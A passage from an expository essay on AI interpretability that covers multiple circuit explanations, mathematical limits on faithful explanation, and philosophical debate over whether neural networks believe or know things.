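These explanations cover very little of the network. The researchers worked out three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. The main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The main components of the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and most of what those connections do remains unexplained.

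Sparse models also take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability, so the researchers do not expect the method to produce leading models. In two preliminary tests, they successfully linked a sparse model to an ordinary one so that changes to a readable part of the sparse model carried over to the ordinary one. They acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

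*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers have an understandable role of their own, which is not true of ordinary models.

### When several circuits fit

More than one circuit might reproduce a model's behaviour perfectly. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested how often this happens, using networks so small that they could try every possibility. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

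They found 85 circuits in this network that gave the right answer every time. The units in each circuit could be interpreted as logic gates in an average of 536 ways, which makes more than 45,000 explanations, most of them incompatible. They also worked in the other direction, starting with two possible algorithms and looking for places in the network that behaved like the algorithms' steps. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 ways altogether.

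Méloux and colleagues found that the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. The number fell when one network had to learn several logic gates at once, but they never found a network with exactly one interpretation.

Some of these conflicts come from describing a unit too simply. Suppose a unit outputs 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. If we treat any output above 0.3 as "on", the unit computes "or", but if we raise the threshold to 0.7, it computes "and". We don't have to choose between these descriptions, because the unit counts how many inputs are 1 and each description leaves out part of that.

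Other conflicts come from redundancy. In an example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), two units, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. A circuit with only A reproduces the behaviour, and so does a circuit with only B. Researchers usually want circuits to have no unnecessary parts, a criterion that *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) calls minimality, but it can't decide between these two because they are equally small. Switching off one unit at a time is more informative. If A alone were responsible, switching it off would change the output from 1 to 0, but the full network's output stays at 1 because B is still 1, which only an explanation that includes both units predicts.

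Minimality is hard to apply even where it would help. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes four notions of a minimal circuit, and a circuit that meets only a weaker one may not be the smallest. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that finding minimal circuits is computationally intractable.

Real language models also show redundancy. The company Goodfire had found 18 units in Qwen3-32B that seemed to be about *The Lion King*. When Goodfire removed them, the model answered a riddle with "Simba" instead of the correct "Scar". In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked how many units such a change needs, using three smaller models and similar two-step questions. He selected 12 units for each question and replaced their values with ones from a question about the first step, such as who the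 main character of *The Lion King* is. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the answer to the first step. Replacing the values of 12 random units never had this effect.

Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. For the *Lion King* question, as few as four units were enough in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no units in common could each change the preferred answer. This happened more often when the model had been less confident, though Yavuz calls that finding exploratory.

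Another of his experiments shows how an explanation can pass a common test without being faithful. He found 12 units that mattered when a small model answered questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random units did almost nothing. This doesn't establish that the 12 units store facts about capitals, because the answers hardly changed when he gave them the values they had taken on other capital questions. The units were supplying a nearly constant signal, and he found no evidence that they held information about any particular city.

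The circuit an analyst finds also depends on the choice of method. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied, within reasonable limits, seven choices that an analyst has to make when looking for a circuit. The resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable, so they were not just different descriptions of the same mechanism.

One of several replies that Méloux and colleagues consider is that we don't need a unique explanation, as long as the one we have lets us predict and control the system. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. This reply works well for an engineer who wants to stop a model from making some mistake, but less well for someone who wants to know why the model rejected her application, because one of two conflicting answers may be false.

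Another reply is that an explanation should reproduce the network's outputs and also predict what happens when we change any part of the network, including the parts the explanation leaves out. This requirement would settle the case of A and B, and it would have exposed the mistake about the capitals. If two explanations make the same predictions about every possible intervention, it is not clear that they conflict in any way that matters. But nobody can try every intervention in a large model, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats finding a sufficient set as an open problem.

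## Do mathematical proofs set a limit on explaining AI?

Researchers have so far explained only small parts of large networks. Better methods might change that, unless a mathematical proof rules it out.

The computer scientist Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that some decisions of advanced AI systems can have no explanation that is both "100% accurate and comprehensible". For example, a neural network might use a hundred facts about each applicant to decide whether to approve a mortgage. A list of all hundred facts and the network's weights would be too complex to understand. Naming only the two most important facts would be easy to understand but would leave out the other 98, which also contributed.

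Yampolskiy compares explaining a decision to compressing a file without losing information. There are eight strings of three bits but only seven shorter strings, including the empty one, so no method can shorten all eight and still let us recover each of them. The same is true at any length. Since a number can encode any combination of model and data, Yampolskiy concludes that some decisions cannot have a shorter account that keeps everything relevant.

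Yampolskiy is writing about a superintelligent system acting in unrestricted domains, and grants that we can explain simple narrow systems, such as one that plays noughts and crosses. Even for a superintelligent system, the counting argument proves only that some strings can't be compressed, not that the system's decisions are among them. Yampolskiy replies to a related point that a system could limit itself to decisions it can explain, but would then make worse ones. This assumes that the best decisions are often incompressible, which the counting argument doesn't show.

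An explanation can also leave things out and still be exactly true. Suppose the mortgage network turns down every applicant who is bankrupt, whatever the other 99 facts are. Then "you are bankrupt" fully explains why a bankrupt applicant was refused, even though the network also multiplied the other 99 facts by weights. Whether short reasons like this exist depends on the network.

The argument does not depend on learning from examples. Yampolskiy expects superintelligent systems that are not neural networks to have the same problem.

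### How long must a faithful explanation be?

In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, Suzuki and Wang (2026) prove a theorem about the length of explanations and conclude that four conditions can't all hold: the system works in a complex environment, it performs well, its explanation is interpretable, and the explanation is completely faithful. They assume only that nobody can understand an explanation that is too long, and do not try to define "interpretable".

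Complexity here means Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given string. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity because a one-line program can print them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity, because usually no program much shorter than the results themselves can produce them. Perplexity measures performance. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 8. The base-2 logarithm of the perplexity, here 3 bits, is called the surprisal. A good model has low surprisal on correct answers.

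For any input x and output y, the theorem states that

−log Q(y|x) + L|e| + 2 log(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

- Q(y|x) is the probability that the system gives output y for input x, so −log Q(y|x) is the surprisal.
- |e| is the number of characters in the explanation e, and L is the number of bits per character, which is 7 for plain English text in the ASCII code.
- 2 log(L|e| + 1) is a small allowance for marking where the explanation ends.
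- C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that turns x into y.
- c is a constant that does not depend on the system, the input or the output.

An explanation counts as completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate the system's output probabilities as precisely as we like. The proof uses such an explanation to send a message. Suppose a friend has the input x and we want to send her the output y. We send the explanation, from which she can calculate the probability of every possible output. Standard codes give short codewords to probable outputs, so we need only about −log Q(y|x) more bits to tell her which output it was. She can now reconstruct y from x, so our message and the fixed decoding program together can't be shorter than the shortest program that turns x into y.

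For example, suppose C(y|x) is 1,000 bits and the surprisal is 200 bits. If we ignore the constant, the explanation and the small allowance must total at least 800 bits. They total about 796 bits with 111 characters and about 803 with 112, so the explanation needs at least 112 characters, about the length of a long sentence.

This is much less than one might expect from a theorem about the limits of explanation. A program can always produce any text by storing and printing it, so C(y|x) is never more than the length of y plus a constant. The theorem therefore never requires an explanation much longer than the output. If a language model answers "Austin", the theorem requires an explanation of at most about six characters. Even that requirement disappears once we include the constant, which must allow for a whole decoding program.

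Suzuki and Wang point out that the inequality also applies to an explanation of the whole model, but it compares that explanation with only one output at a time. If a chatbot never writes more than 10,000 characters, the theorem can't require an explanation of everything the chatbot does to be much longer than 10,000 characters. At the reading speed they cite, reading that many characters would take about nine minutes.

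### What follows for governance?

Suzuki and Wang conclude that regulators and companies should assume that explanations of AI will never be completely faithful. They illustrate why length matters with a language model's parameter file, which is completely faithful but far too long to follow, like the nine-month recital of ResNet50's parameters. But the example doesn't show that the shortest faithful explanation is also too long, and the theorem gives no reason to think it is when the outputs are short.

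Regulators often care about short outputs. For example, Li (2026) notes in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* that the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give a specific reason when they turn someone down. The output is "approve" or "deny", so the theorem sets no useful minimum on the length of the explanation. It may still be wise to assume that explanations will be incomplete, because researchers have explained so little of any large model. But that reason comes from experience, and better methods could change it.

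Suzuki and Wang anticipate the complaint that they treat the system as a black box. They reply that the same theorem applies if we count the network's internal values as part of the output. The output is then very long, and the shortest explanation may be long too. However, this explanation would have to let us reproduce every internal value, which is far more than a person needs to understand why a network labelled a photograph "cat".

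Their definition of a completely faithful explanation is too strict in one way and too lenient in another. Suppose a short program prints a stored telephone directory on request. "It prints the stored directory" is all we want to know about why the program gave that output, but it isn't completely faithful in their sense because nobody could work out the telephone numbers from it. Now suppose a model always answers "Austin" to a certain question. The single word "Austin", read as "it will certainly give this answer", is completely faithful for that question, although it doesn't explain the answer at all.

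The directory also shows that the theorem does not depend on induction. Suzuki and Wang define an AI system as any computable way of getting from inputs to outputs, with or without random numbers, so the theorem also covers programs that people wrote by hand.

The theorem can also set no minimum when the environment is complex only because it is random. If the correct output is a fresh series of 1,000 coin tosses, its complexity will be about 1,000 bits, but so will the surprisal of the best possible system, so the explanation doesn't have to supply anything. Suzuki and Wang reply that a complex output can still be predictable. If the correct output is always the same patternless series, a good system has almost no surprisal, and the explanation must contain the series. How closely human language resembles this second case is an empirical question, and they acknowledge that there is little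 hope of calculating the complexity of a real environment.

### Explaining the whole model exactly

An exact account of a model that has learned a million facts should be long, because it has to contain all of them. Suzuki and Wang's inequality captures this only if we treat a million questions as a single input. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) gives a more direct result, using Kolmogorov complexity. A function with lower complexity than the model can't be the same function, so a simpler stand-in for the model must get some inputs wrong.

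But a function can be much simpler than the network that computes it. If a network like the one that learned to add on a circle gets every sum right, a one-line program gives the same answers. So Rao's theorem rules out a short, exact explanation of a very large network only when the function itself is complex. The function that a general-purpose language model computes is probably complex, but nobody can calculate how complex, because no algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general.

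Rao then proves that no regulations can secure unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error all at once. Rao treats an explanation as understandable if it is a function below some fixed complexity. If models can have any complexity, some will exceed that limit, and every explanation of them within the limit will be wrong somewhere. This is a sound objection to a law that requires a short and perfect account of a whole model. But Rao also shows that an explanation can be much simpler if it only has to be accurate near one case, which is usually what a rejected applicant wants.

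Like the directory example, this result also applies to hand-written programs. A tax code with thousands of special cases has no short exact summary either, even though legislators wrote every line.

### Scores that can't answer the question

Some impossibility results concern a particular kind of explanation. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) covers methods that score each feature of a model's input, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along a path from a baseline input to the real one. Both methods are "complete", meaning that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. They are also "linear", meaning that if a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get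 on its own.

These properties can make the scores useless for deciding what to change, even though they sound good. Suppose two banks use the number of credit cards a person has to predict whether that person will repay a loan.

| Number of cards | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.40 |

Maria has four cards, and the baseline is a person with none. Since there is only one feature, completeness fixes its score at 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 for both banks. Maria might conclude from this positive score that another card would help her, which is true at Bank A but not at Bank B.

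Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can happen with any complete and linear method, as long as the possible models include enough functions made of straight pieces, as neural networks do. Suppose Maria uses the score to guess whether another card would help. Her sensitivity is the chance that she recognises a model in which it would help, and her specificity is the chance that she recognises one in which it wouldn't. If we want guarantees that hold for every possible model, then

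specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

She could do as well by tossing a coin, which would make her right about each bank half the time. If she says "it helps" 80% of the time when she sees a score of 0.20, she will be right about Bank A 80% of the time and about Bank B only 20%.

A guarantee for every possible model is a demanding standard, so the researchers also looked at less extreme cases. For a family of very simple curves, they proved that the score has the wrong sign more than a quarter of the time. They then trained neural networks on eight standard datasets and compared the scores with what happened when they changed the features. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. Simpler methods such as LIME did better on some tabular datasets, but on images every method they tried was close to chance.

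The theorem doesn't cover linear models, where these scores work well, or gradients, which correctly detect whether a sufficiently small change to a feature matters. And if Maria can use the banks' programs, she can easily check by entering five cards and seeing what happens. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of repeated testing once people have decided exactly what they want to know. So the theorem limits what we can learn from one summary of a model, but we can often get around that limit by testing the model on more inputs.

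The proof holds however the model was made, even if someone typed both banks' tables by hand. Learning from data might even help, since it might rarely produce models like Bank B's. The researchers accept this possibility, but in their experiments any such help was too small to make SHAP and Integrated Gradients reliable.

### Explanations that exist but are hard to find

A short explanation may exist even though no computer can find it in a reasonable time. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) examines how hard it is to find circuits inside neural networks. One problem it studies is finding a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the whole network for a particular input. This problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size,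 unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Trying every combination of neurons is impractical, since even a network with 100 neurons has about 10³⁰ combinations.

The difficulty remains even when the network is shallow, and for many such problems even a nearly smallest circuit is hard to find. But Adolfi and colleagues also found easier problems whose answers are still useful. We can ask for a working circuit that contains at least one neuron it needs, even if it also contains some it doesn't. The whole network gives the right output and an empty one doesn't, so if we remove neurons one at a time, some removal must turn a working circuit into a broken one. With 1,000 neurons, we can find such a removal in about ten tests by repeatedly halving the range we search.

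Similar results apply to explanations in terms of inputs. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) study sufficient reasons, which are sets of features that fix the output whatever the other features are. "You are bankrupt" was a sufficient reason in the mortgage example. They also study contrastive reasons, which are sets of features we could change to get a different output. In 2020 Barceló and colleagues showed that finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard for decision trees and harder still for neural networks. Finding the smallest contrastive reason is easy for trees but NP-hard for networks.

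These reasons are often long because they must hold without exception, so researchers also allow reasons that hold with, say, 90% probability. This can make the search for a reason harder, as the eight borrowers in the loan example show. The tree predicts that borrower H will repay, although H has missed a payment, because H earns £50,000. For a borrower picked at random from the eight, the chance that the tree predicts repayment is 5/8, or about 63%. If we pick only among those who have missed a payment, as H has, the chance falls to 25%. If we also fix income at H's level, it rises to 100%. Adding one feature to a reason can therefore lower the probability before adding another raises it, so a program can't safely build or trim the reason one feature at a time.

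This problem disappears when we average over all the borrowers instead of explaining one. If we pick two borrowers at random, the tree makes the same prediction for both about 53% of the time, or 81% if they have the same payment record. Bassan and colleagues prove that requiring another feature to match never lowers such an average. A program can therefore start with all the features and discard them one at a time until it can discard no more. They show that this takes a reasonable amount of time even for neural networks, if we measure the probabilities on a fixed set of data. For single decisions, the corresponding problem is NP-hard even for decision trees.

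So it can be easier to find out which features matter in general than to find a minimal reason for one decision. Rao found the reverse for length, with explanations of single cases potentially simpler than general ones. The two results are compatible, because a short reason can be hard to find.

NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and computers routinely solve many practical instances of NP-hard problems. Adolfi and colleagues defend studying the worst case by pointing to experiments in which current methods find unfaithful circuits. Still, these explanation problems are hard even for decision trees, which are among the most readable models. A person can follow a small tree's questions without knowing the smallest sufficient reason for its answer. The proofs start from a finished tree or network, so they also hold if someone chose its questions or weights by hand.

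### When the data change

An explanation that matches a model on almost all current cases may fail on future ones. In the law school example, a straight line closely matched the network's decisions for applicants with typical test scores but not for those with very high ones. If more people with very high scores apply next year, the line will be wrong more often, even if the network hasn't changed.

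Li proves a general version of this. Suppose an explanation's predictions are, on average, almost as good as those of the true rule, with a difference of at most ε. Suppose also that in some group of cases the explanation does worse by at least δ on average. If a share λ of the data is replaced with cases from that group, the explanation will do worse than the true rule by at least

λδ − ε

Suppose we count the network's decisions as correct, and the line misclassifies at most 1% of all applicants but 40% of high scorers. If high scorers replace a tenth of the applicants, the line will misclassify at least 0.1 × 40% − 1% = 3% of the new group.

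Li takes this to show that no single simplified explanation can be faithful under every distribution of data. But the theorem assumes the explanation is wrong for some group. If we explain the loan tree by printing it, there is no such group, so the explanation stays true however the borrowers change. For simplified explanations, the theorem is a useful reason to test them on unusual cases before relying on them.

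The theorem would be just as true of a summary of a hand-written rule. But another of Li's arguments, about why people end up with the wrong explanation, does involve induction. Li generated 10,000 artificial credit scores from a simple formula, trained several kinds of model to predict them accurately, and calculated SHAP values for each model. The values differed between models. The average contribution of credit history, for example, should have been 31.25 points, but it was 27.7 for one model and 35.4 for another. Two of the models also reversed the order of the two least important features. Li argues that with only a finite set of examples, we can't tell from the data alone which model has the relationships right.

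This is a limit on what we can learn about credit scores from examples. Li uses "faithful" to mean true to the relationships in the data, not to the model. If two models work differently, correct explanations of them should differ too.

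## Can a system know something without believing it?

We can ask whether the cat network knows that there is a cat even if no one can explain its label. Demin and Frolov divide knowledge into three parts: a state that carries information, the truth of that state, and its reliability. They ask which of these a narrow system can have.

Demin and Frolov start from a broad definition of belief, under which people believe something if they think of it with acceptance. A machine can meet this definition if any sufficiently complex information processing counts as thinking and treating something as true counts as accepting it. For example, a bank's voice assistant tells a customer how to buy a ticket with cashback as if the instructions were correct. Demin and Frolov conclude that neural networks can have beliefs in this weak sense. A stricter sense would also require the network to understand what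 the belief means.

They think that if the cat network's internal state counts as a belief, the cat on the mat makes that belief true. They count a system as reliable only if it could not easily have been wrong, so a network that recognises this cat should also recognise cats in ten similar pictures. Networks can do this for some tasks, although it is hard to say which pictures count as similar.

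Demin and Frolov say early on that machines already have all three parts, on a suitable interpretation, but they conclude that machines can have only reliability. Both statements can be true only if knowledge requires more than the weak sort of belief.

They also describe three positions on what machines lack. On a view they associate with the philosophers Donald Davidson and Fred Dretske, machines have too few representations, and overly simple ones, so machines differ from people only in degree. Functionalists such as Daniel Dennett think some machines already have beliefs. Others think no computation could produce a belief. To choose between these positions, we need to know what a belief is.

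### The beliefs of a thermostat

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) ascribed three possible beliefs to a simple thermostat: that the room is too hot, too cold or about right. He also ascribed to it the goal of keeping the room about right, but no opinion about who won the battle of Waterloo and no beliefs about its own beliefs.

McCarthy admitted that we can understand a thermostat perfectly well without ascribing beliefs to it, and that his claim that it has them was partly a provocation. Talk of beliefs becomes more useful when a system is complicated or we can't see its internal state. When it got too hot upstairs in McCarthy's house, one possibility was that the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was cold there, and another was that the furnace's thermostat mistakenly believed the water was too cold. The actual cause was a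 stuck valve, but both possibilities were sensible to check.

McCarthy set conditions for ascribing beliefs to a system. The beliefs should be mostly consistent, change sensibly in response to what the system observes, and include some of their own obvious consequences. Together with the system's goals, they should account for its behaviour. If two sets of beliefs do this equally well, we should choose the smaller one, so we should ascribe no beliefs to a stone.

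By these criteria, we can say that the cat network believes a picture shows a cat. Ascribing this belief lets us predict the network's output for a new photograph without doing millions of multiplications. But the belief explains only the label. A child who believes that a picture shows a cat will also say that it shows an animal, and that the animal might scratch. The network couldn't use these further beliefs, so given McCarthy's preference for small sets of beliefs, we have no reason to ascribe them.

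In *True Believers*, Dennett contrasts two views on whether beliefs we ascribe because it is useful are really there. A realist thinks that having a belief is like having a virus, an objective fact about what is inside someone. An interpretationist thinks it is more like having style, where the answer depends on what interests us. Dennett combines the two views. He thinks beliefs are objective, but that we can detect them only by taking the "intentional stance", which means treating something as a rational agent and predicting what it will do from its beliefs and goals. According to *Dennett's Ark*, in the London Review of Books, he sometimes applies this stance even to thermostats.

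Dennett imagines Martians who can predict the movement of every particle on Earth. A woman answers the telephone and asks her husband, who is bringing his boss to dinner, to pick up some wine. Anyone who overhears her can predict that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martians could calculate this too, but if they knew nothing of beliefs and desires, they would miss a real pattern, and the listener's success would seem miraculous to them.

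We could also say that a lectern believes it is in the best place in the world and wants to stay there, but this doesn't help us predict anything, since we already knew it wouldn't move. The thermostat is a borderline case. Its states could hardly be about anything specific, because the same device would work as well in a fish tank, where it would "believe" that the water was too cold. Dennett argues that a system's beliefs become more definite as we give it more ways of sensing and acting on things.

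The cat network has the same problem. Its state might be about cats, photographs of cats, or a furry texture common in such photographs, and the label "cat" fits all three. Dennett's test is how much of a system's behaviour, in how many different situations, we can predict by assuming that it has particular beliefs. For the cat network, this assumption lets us predict only one kind of output, and only when the pictures are ordinary. It lets us predict far more about a general-purpose model that can describe the cat, suggest what to feed it and repair a program that counts cats.

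### Dispositions and inner representations

Many philosophers identify beliefs with dispositions. If you believe that the milk has gone off, you will tend not to pour it into your tea, to say so if someone asks, and to be surprised if it tastes fine. On this account, whether a system believes something depends on how many of the usual dispositions it has and how consistently it shows them. The thermostat and the cat network each have one. If a person has only some of the dispositions, there may be no clear answer to whether they hold the belief, and the same could be true of a machine.

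On a representational account, whether a system believes something also depends on its internal states. Dretske described belief as an "inner representation of the world", as Buckwalter, Rose and Turri (2013) note in *Belief through thick and thin*. Two systems could then behave alike even though only one has the belief. A thermostat has a very simple candidate for such a representation, often a metal strip that bends with the temperature and switches on the heating. In the cat network, we would have to find a state that carries information about cats and that later layers use.

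Researchers have found such states in language models, including the Texas features that led Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer "Austin". Those features show that the model represented Texas and used the representation, but they don't show belief, because a model that summarises a novel also represents things that are false. Rosa (2026), in *Can machines be uncertain?*, asks what distinguishes a system that believes something from one that supposes it. A plausible answer is that a system relies on its beliefs across unrelated tasks and revises them when it gets evidence against them.

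Rosa applies a similar test to uncertainty. Suppose a medical program stores a probability of 0.9 that a patient has a disease. If we ask for the probability that the patient does not have it, the program should answer 0.1. If it answers 1, the stored number did not make it uncertain in the way a doctor is.

The cat network passes a version of this test, but too easily. If it gives "cat" a probability of 0.9, the other labels share the remaining 0.1, because the program forces the probabilities to add up to 1. This would happen even with random weights. A better test would be whether the network's uncertainty affects anything else, for example by triggering a request for a clearer picture.

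### Does belief require the concept of error?

Davidson set a much higher standard. In *Rational Animals* (1982), he argued that only creatures with language have beliefs, roughly as follows:

1. To have beliefs, a creature must have the concept of belief.
2. To have the concept of belief, it must understand that a belief can be false, and so that how things are can differ from how it takes them to be.
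3. Only a creature that communicates with others in a language can understand this.
4. So only creatures with language have beliefs.

Davidson supported the first two steps with an example about surprise. Suppose I believe there is a coin in my pocket, and then I find the pocket empty. To be surprised, he said, I have to recognise that my belief was false. He supported the third step by suggesting that we get the idea of an objective world by comparing our reactions with other people's reactions to the same things.

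A thermostat with a faulty thermometer can be wrong, but it has no concept of being wrong. The same is true of the cat network. During training, a program measured the network's errors and adjusted its weights, but this did not give the network any idea that its labels might be false. By Davidson's argument, then, neither has beliefs.

Language models are harder to judge, because they write sentences such as "I was mistaken about the date". For Davidson, it would matter whether they use such sentences to really communicate with other speakers about things they share. A model that can inspect the same photograph as its user and change its description when the user points something out comes closer to this than one that has only processed text.

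Demin and Frolov point out that Davidson's argument also denies beliefs to young children and animals, and that the well-known objections to it carry over to machines. The most obvious objection is to the first step. A dog that expected food may be surprised to find its bowl empty without having any thoughts about its expectations. Rosa similarly argues that small children and animals can be uncertain before they can think about what they know. If that is right, having beliefs may require a system to respond to its errors, but it doesn't require a concept of error.

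### Attitudes without a mind

Rosa doesn't require a machine to be conscious, or even to have a full-blown mind, before we ascribe attitudes to it. Following the philosopher David Chalmers, Rosa thinks the question is easier to investigate without that requirement. We can ask what role a representation plays in a system, or whether ascribing an attitude makes good sense of what the system does.

Thalmann (2026), in *Do Artificial Neural Networks Know?*, is more sceptical. On the traditional view, someone who believes something has a point of view and can give and respond to reasons. Thalmann concludes that the analysis of knowledge as justified true belief does not straightforwardly apply to neural networks, and instead sees a network as an instrument whose outputs can carry knowledge. On this account, the knowledge belongs mainly to the human practice of training, testing and correcting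 the network, much as a laboratory knows the results its instruments record.

The two sides disagree less than it may seem. Rosa allows that we might use "belief" in a technical sense, and Thalmann allows that a network's well-calibrated probabilities can play a role like that of knowledge. They could agree about everything the cat network does, but would be more likely to disagree about a language model that defends its answer. Such models often change an answer when someone gives them a good reason, but they sometimes also abandon a correct answer in response to a bad objection. If belief requires responding to reasons, this behavior is evidence both for and against their having beliefs.

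### The unconfident examinee

So far we have assumed that a system without beliefs can't know anything. In 1966 the philosopher Colin Radford challenged this with the case of Jean, who is sure he knows no English history. When someone asks him for dates, such as the year of Queen Elizabeth's death, he feels he is guessing. But he gets many right, and concludes he must have known some history after all. Radford thought that Jean knew that Elizabeth died in 1603 but did not believe it.

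Most philosophers were unconvinced. In 1969 David Armstrong replied that the case was too unclear to test a theory of knowledge. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2011), in *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, instead asked people without philosophical training. They wrote five stories, one of them about Kate, who has studied the date of Elizabeth's death but panics in an exam and writes "1603" as a guess. Passers-by on a university campus each read one story. For each story, 30 people said whether the character knew the fact, and another 30 said whether the character believed it.

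| Story | Said "knows" | Said "believes" |
|---|---|---|
| Kate feels that she is guessing the date | 87% | 37% |
| A driver forgets that a bridge is closed | 67% | 50% |
| A professor has evidence that athletes are able students but treats them as if they were not | 63% | 23% |
| After a horror film, a woman shouts when her friend turns on a tap | 83% | 30% |
| A husband denies the obvious signs of his wife's affair | 87% | 67% |

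On average, 77% ascribed knowledge and 41% ascribed belief. The difference was statistically significant for Kate, for the professor and for the woman who had watched the film. When the researchers asked 40 other people directly whether someone can know something without believing it, 21 said yes.

Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel suggest that knowledge is a capacity and belief is a tendency. A juggler can know how to juggle six balls and still drop them most of the time. Similarly, the driver can remember that the bridge is closed and act on it, although he tends to forget.

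This could describe language models quite well. Suppose a model gives 1603 when we ask it directly for the date, but a wrong year when the question comes up in a story. It has the capacity to give the right answer but no consistent tendency to do so. We should not credit it with knowledge just because some prompt produces the right year, since other prompts might produce all the wrong years too. Kate's answer counts because it came from what she had learned, and we would need evidence that the model's answer did too.

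### What did people mean by "believe"?

In *Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief*, Rose and Schaffer (2012) think the participants took "believe" to mean conscious endorsement. Knowledge can't require that, because people know that 7 + 5 = 12 even while they are asleep. It requires only dispositional belief, which Rose and Schaffer define as information available to the mind. They argue that Kate still has this belief and that her panic temporarily stops it from showing, just as careful packing stops a fragile glass from breaking without making it less fragile.

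They first repeated the experiment with Kate's story, but asked each person both questions. Of 35 people, 18 said that she knew the date but did not believe it, which supported the original result. They then asked other people the same questions, but explained that Kate could still "believe" the date if it was stored in her memory, even if she could not recall it. Of these 46 people, only 9 said that she knew the date but did not believe it, and 28 said that she both knew and believed it.

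This wording almost gives away the answer, because it defines belief as holding information and the story says Kate had memorised the date. In a subtler version, the researchers added a classmate who was sleeping through the exam, and asked what he believed before asking about Kate. Only 10 of 53 people then said Kate knew without believing, while 25 said she both knew and believed. So people seem to use "believe" in more than one sense.

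The conscious sense does not explain every case. Murray, Sytsma and Livengood (2012), in *God Knows (But does God Believe?)*, suggest that belief requires mental assent and knowledge does not. In one of their examples, Karen accepts her parents' teaching that the sun goes round the earth but gives the correct answer in a physics exam. Buckwalter and colleagues report that 46% of participants said she knew the earth goes round the sun but did not believe it. Asked about a dog that barks four times in response to 2 + 2, 28% said the dog knew the answer without believing it.

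Buckwalter and colleagues reply that knowledge requires only "thin" belief, which is representing something as true and storing it. "Thick" belief adds, for example, emotional endorsement or a readiness to promote the idea. When they asked people whether a character thinks the fact is true "at least on some level", people answered as if knowledge does require belief.

Surveys like these can show how people use the words, but not what knowledge is. They are still useful here because the dispute has reduced the belief that knowledge requires to something quite modest. A machine that represents a fact as true and stores it would seem to meet that requirement. Buckwalter and colleagues are more cautious, and left out a cash register case that Murray and colleagues had asked about because it raised deep questions about what has a mind.

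### Taking belief out of knowledge

Timothy Williamson thinks that everyone who knows something believes it. But in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), he argued that knowledge is a basic state of mind and that we can't build it by adding further conditions to belief. Similarly, everything red is coloured, but we can't define red as "coloured" plus some other property that doesn't itself mention red.

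Williamson's view doesn't make it easier for a machine to know things. Demin and Frolov check the cat network for an information-carrying state, truth and reliability, one at a time. If Williamson is right, a network could meet all three conditions and still not know something, so these checks can't show that the cat network knows anything.

Williamson (2020), in *Knowledge, Credence, and the Strength of Belief*, adds that the belief in question is usually outright belief, not a degree of belief. The cat network produces only a degree for each label, and the program outputs the label with the highest degree. ResNet50 labelled the Komodo dragon a snake with a probability of 24%. A person who was only 24% sure would not believe it was a snake, even if every alternative seemed less likely. So the label alone does not show that a network has an outright belief.

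Dretske's account shows most clearly what is left when we remove belief. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), he said that a signal carries the information that a room is cold only if

P(cold | signal, k) = 1 and P(cold | k) < 1

where k is what the receiver already knows. In other words, the signal makes certain something that was not certain before. Someone then knows that the room is cold if this information causes them to believe it. The cat network would often fail this strict test. If 3 in 100 of the pictures it labels "cat" show something else, the probability of a cat given the label is only 0.97.

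Suppose knowledge requires information but not belief. The rings in a tree trunk carry information about the tree's age, but the tree doesn't know how old it is. We could also require the system to use the information to control what it does. This excludes the tree but includes the thermostat, and few people would say a thermostat knows anything. McCarthy was happy to say it does. He even wanted to say that a thermostat still knows whether the room is too cold after someone has cut its wires to the furnace, because describing it this way would help us repair it.

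So knowledge seems to require more than useful information, even if it requires less than full belief. In the blog post *problematizing b condition on knowledge*, Schwitzgebel (2013) agrees that a fact has to register with a person in some way before they can know it, but calls the question of how to understand this registering "wide open".

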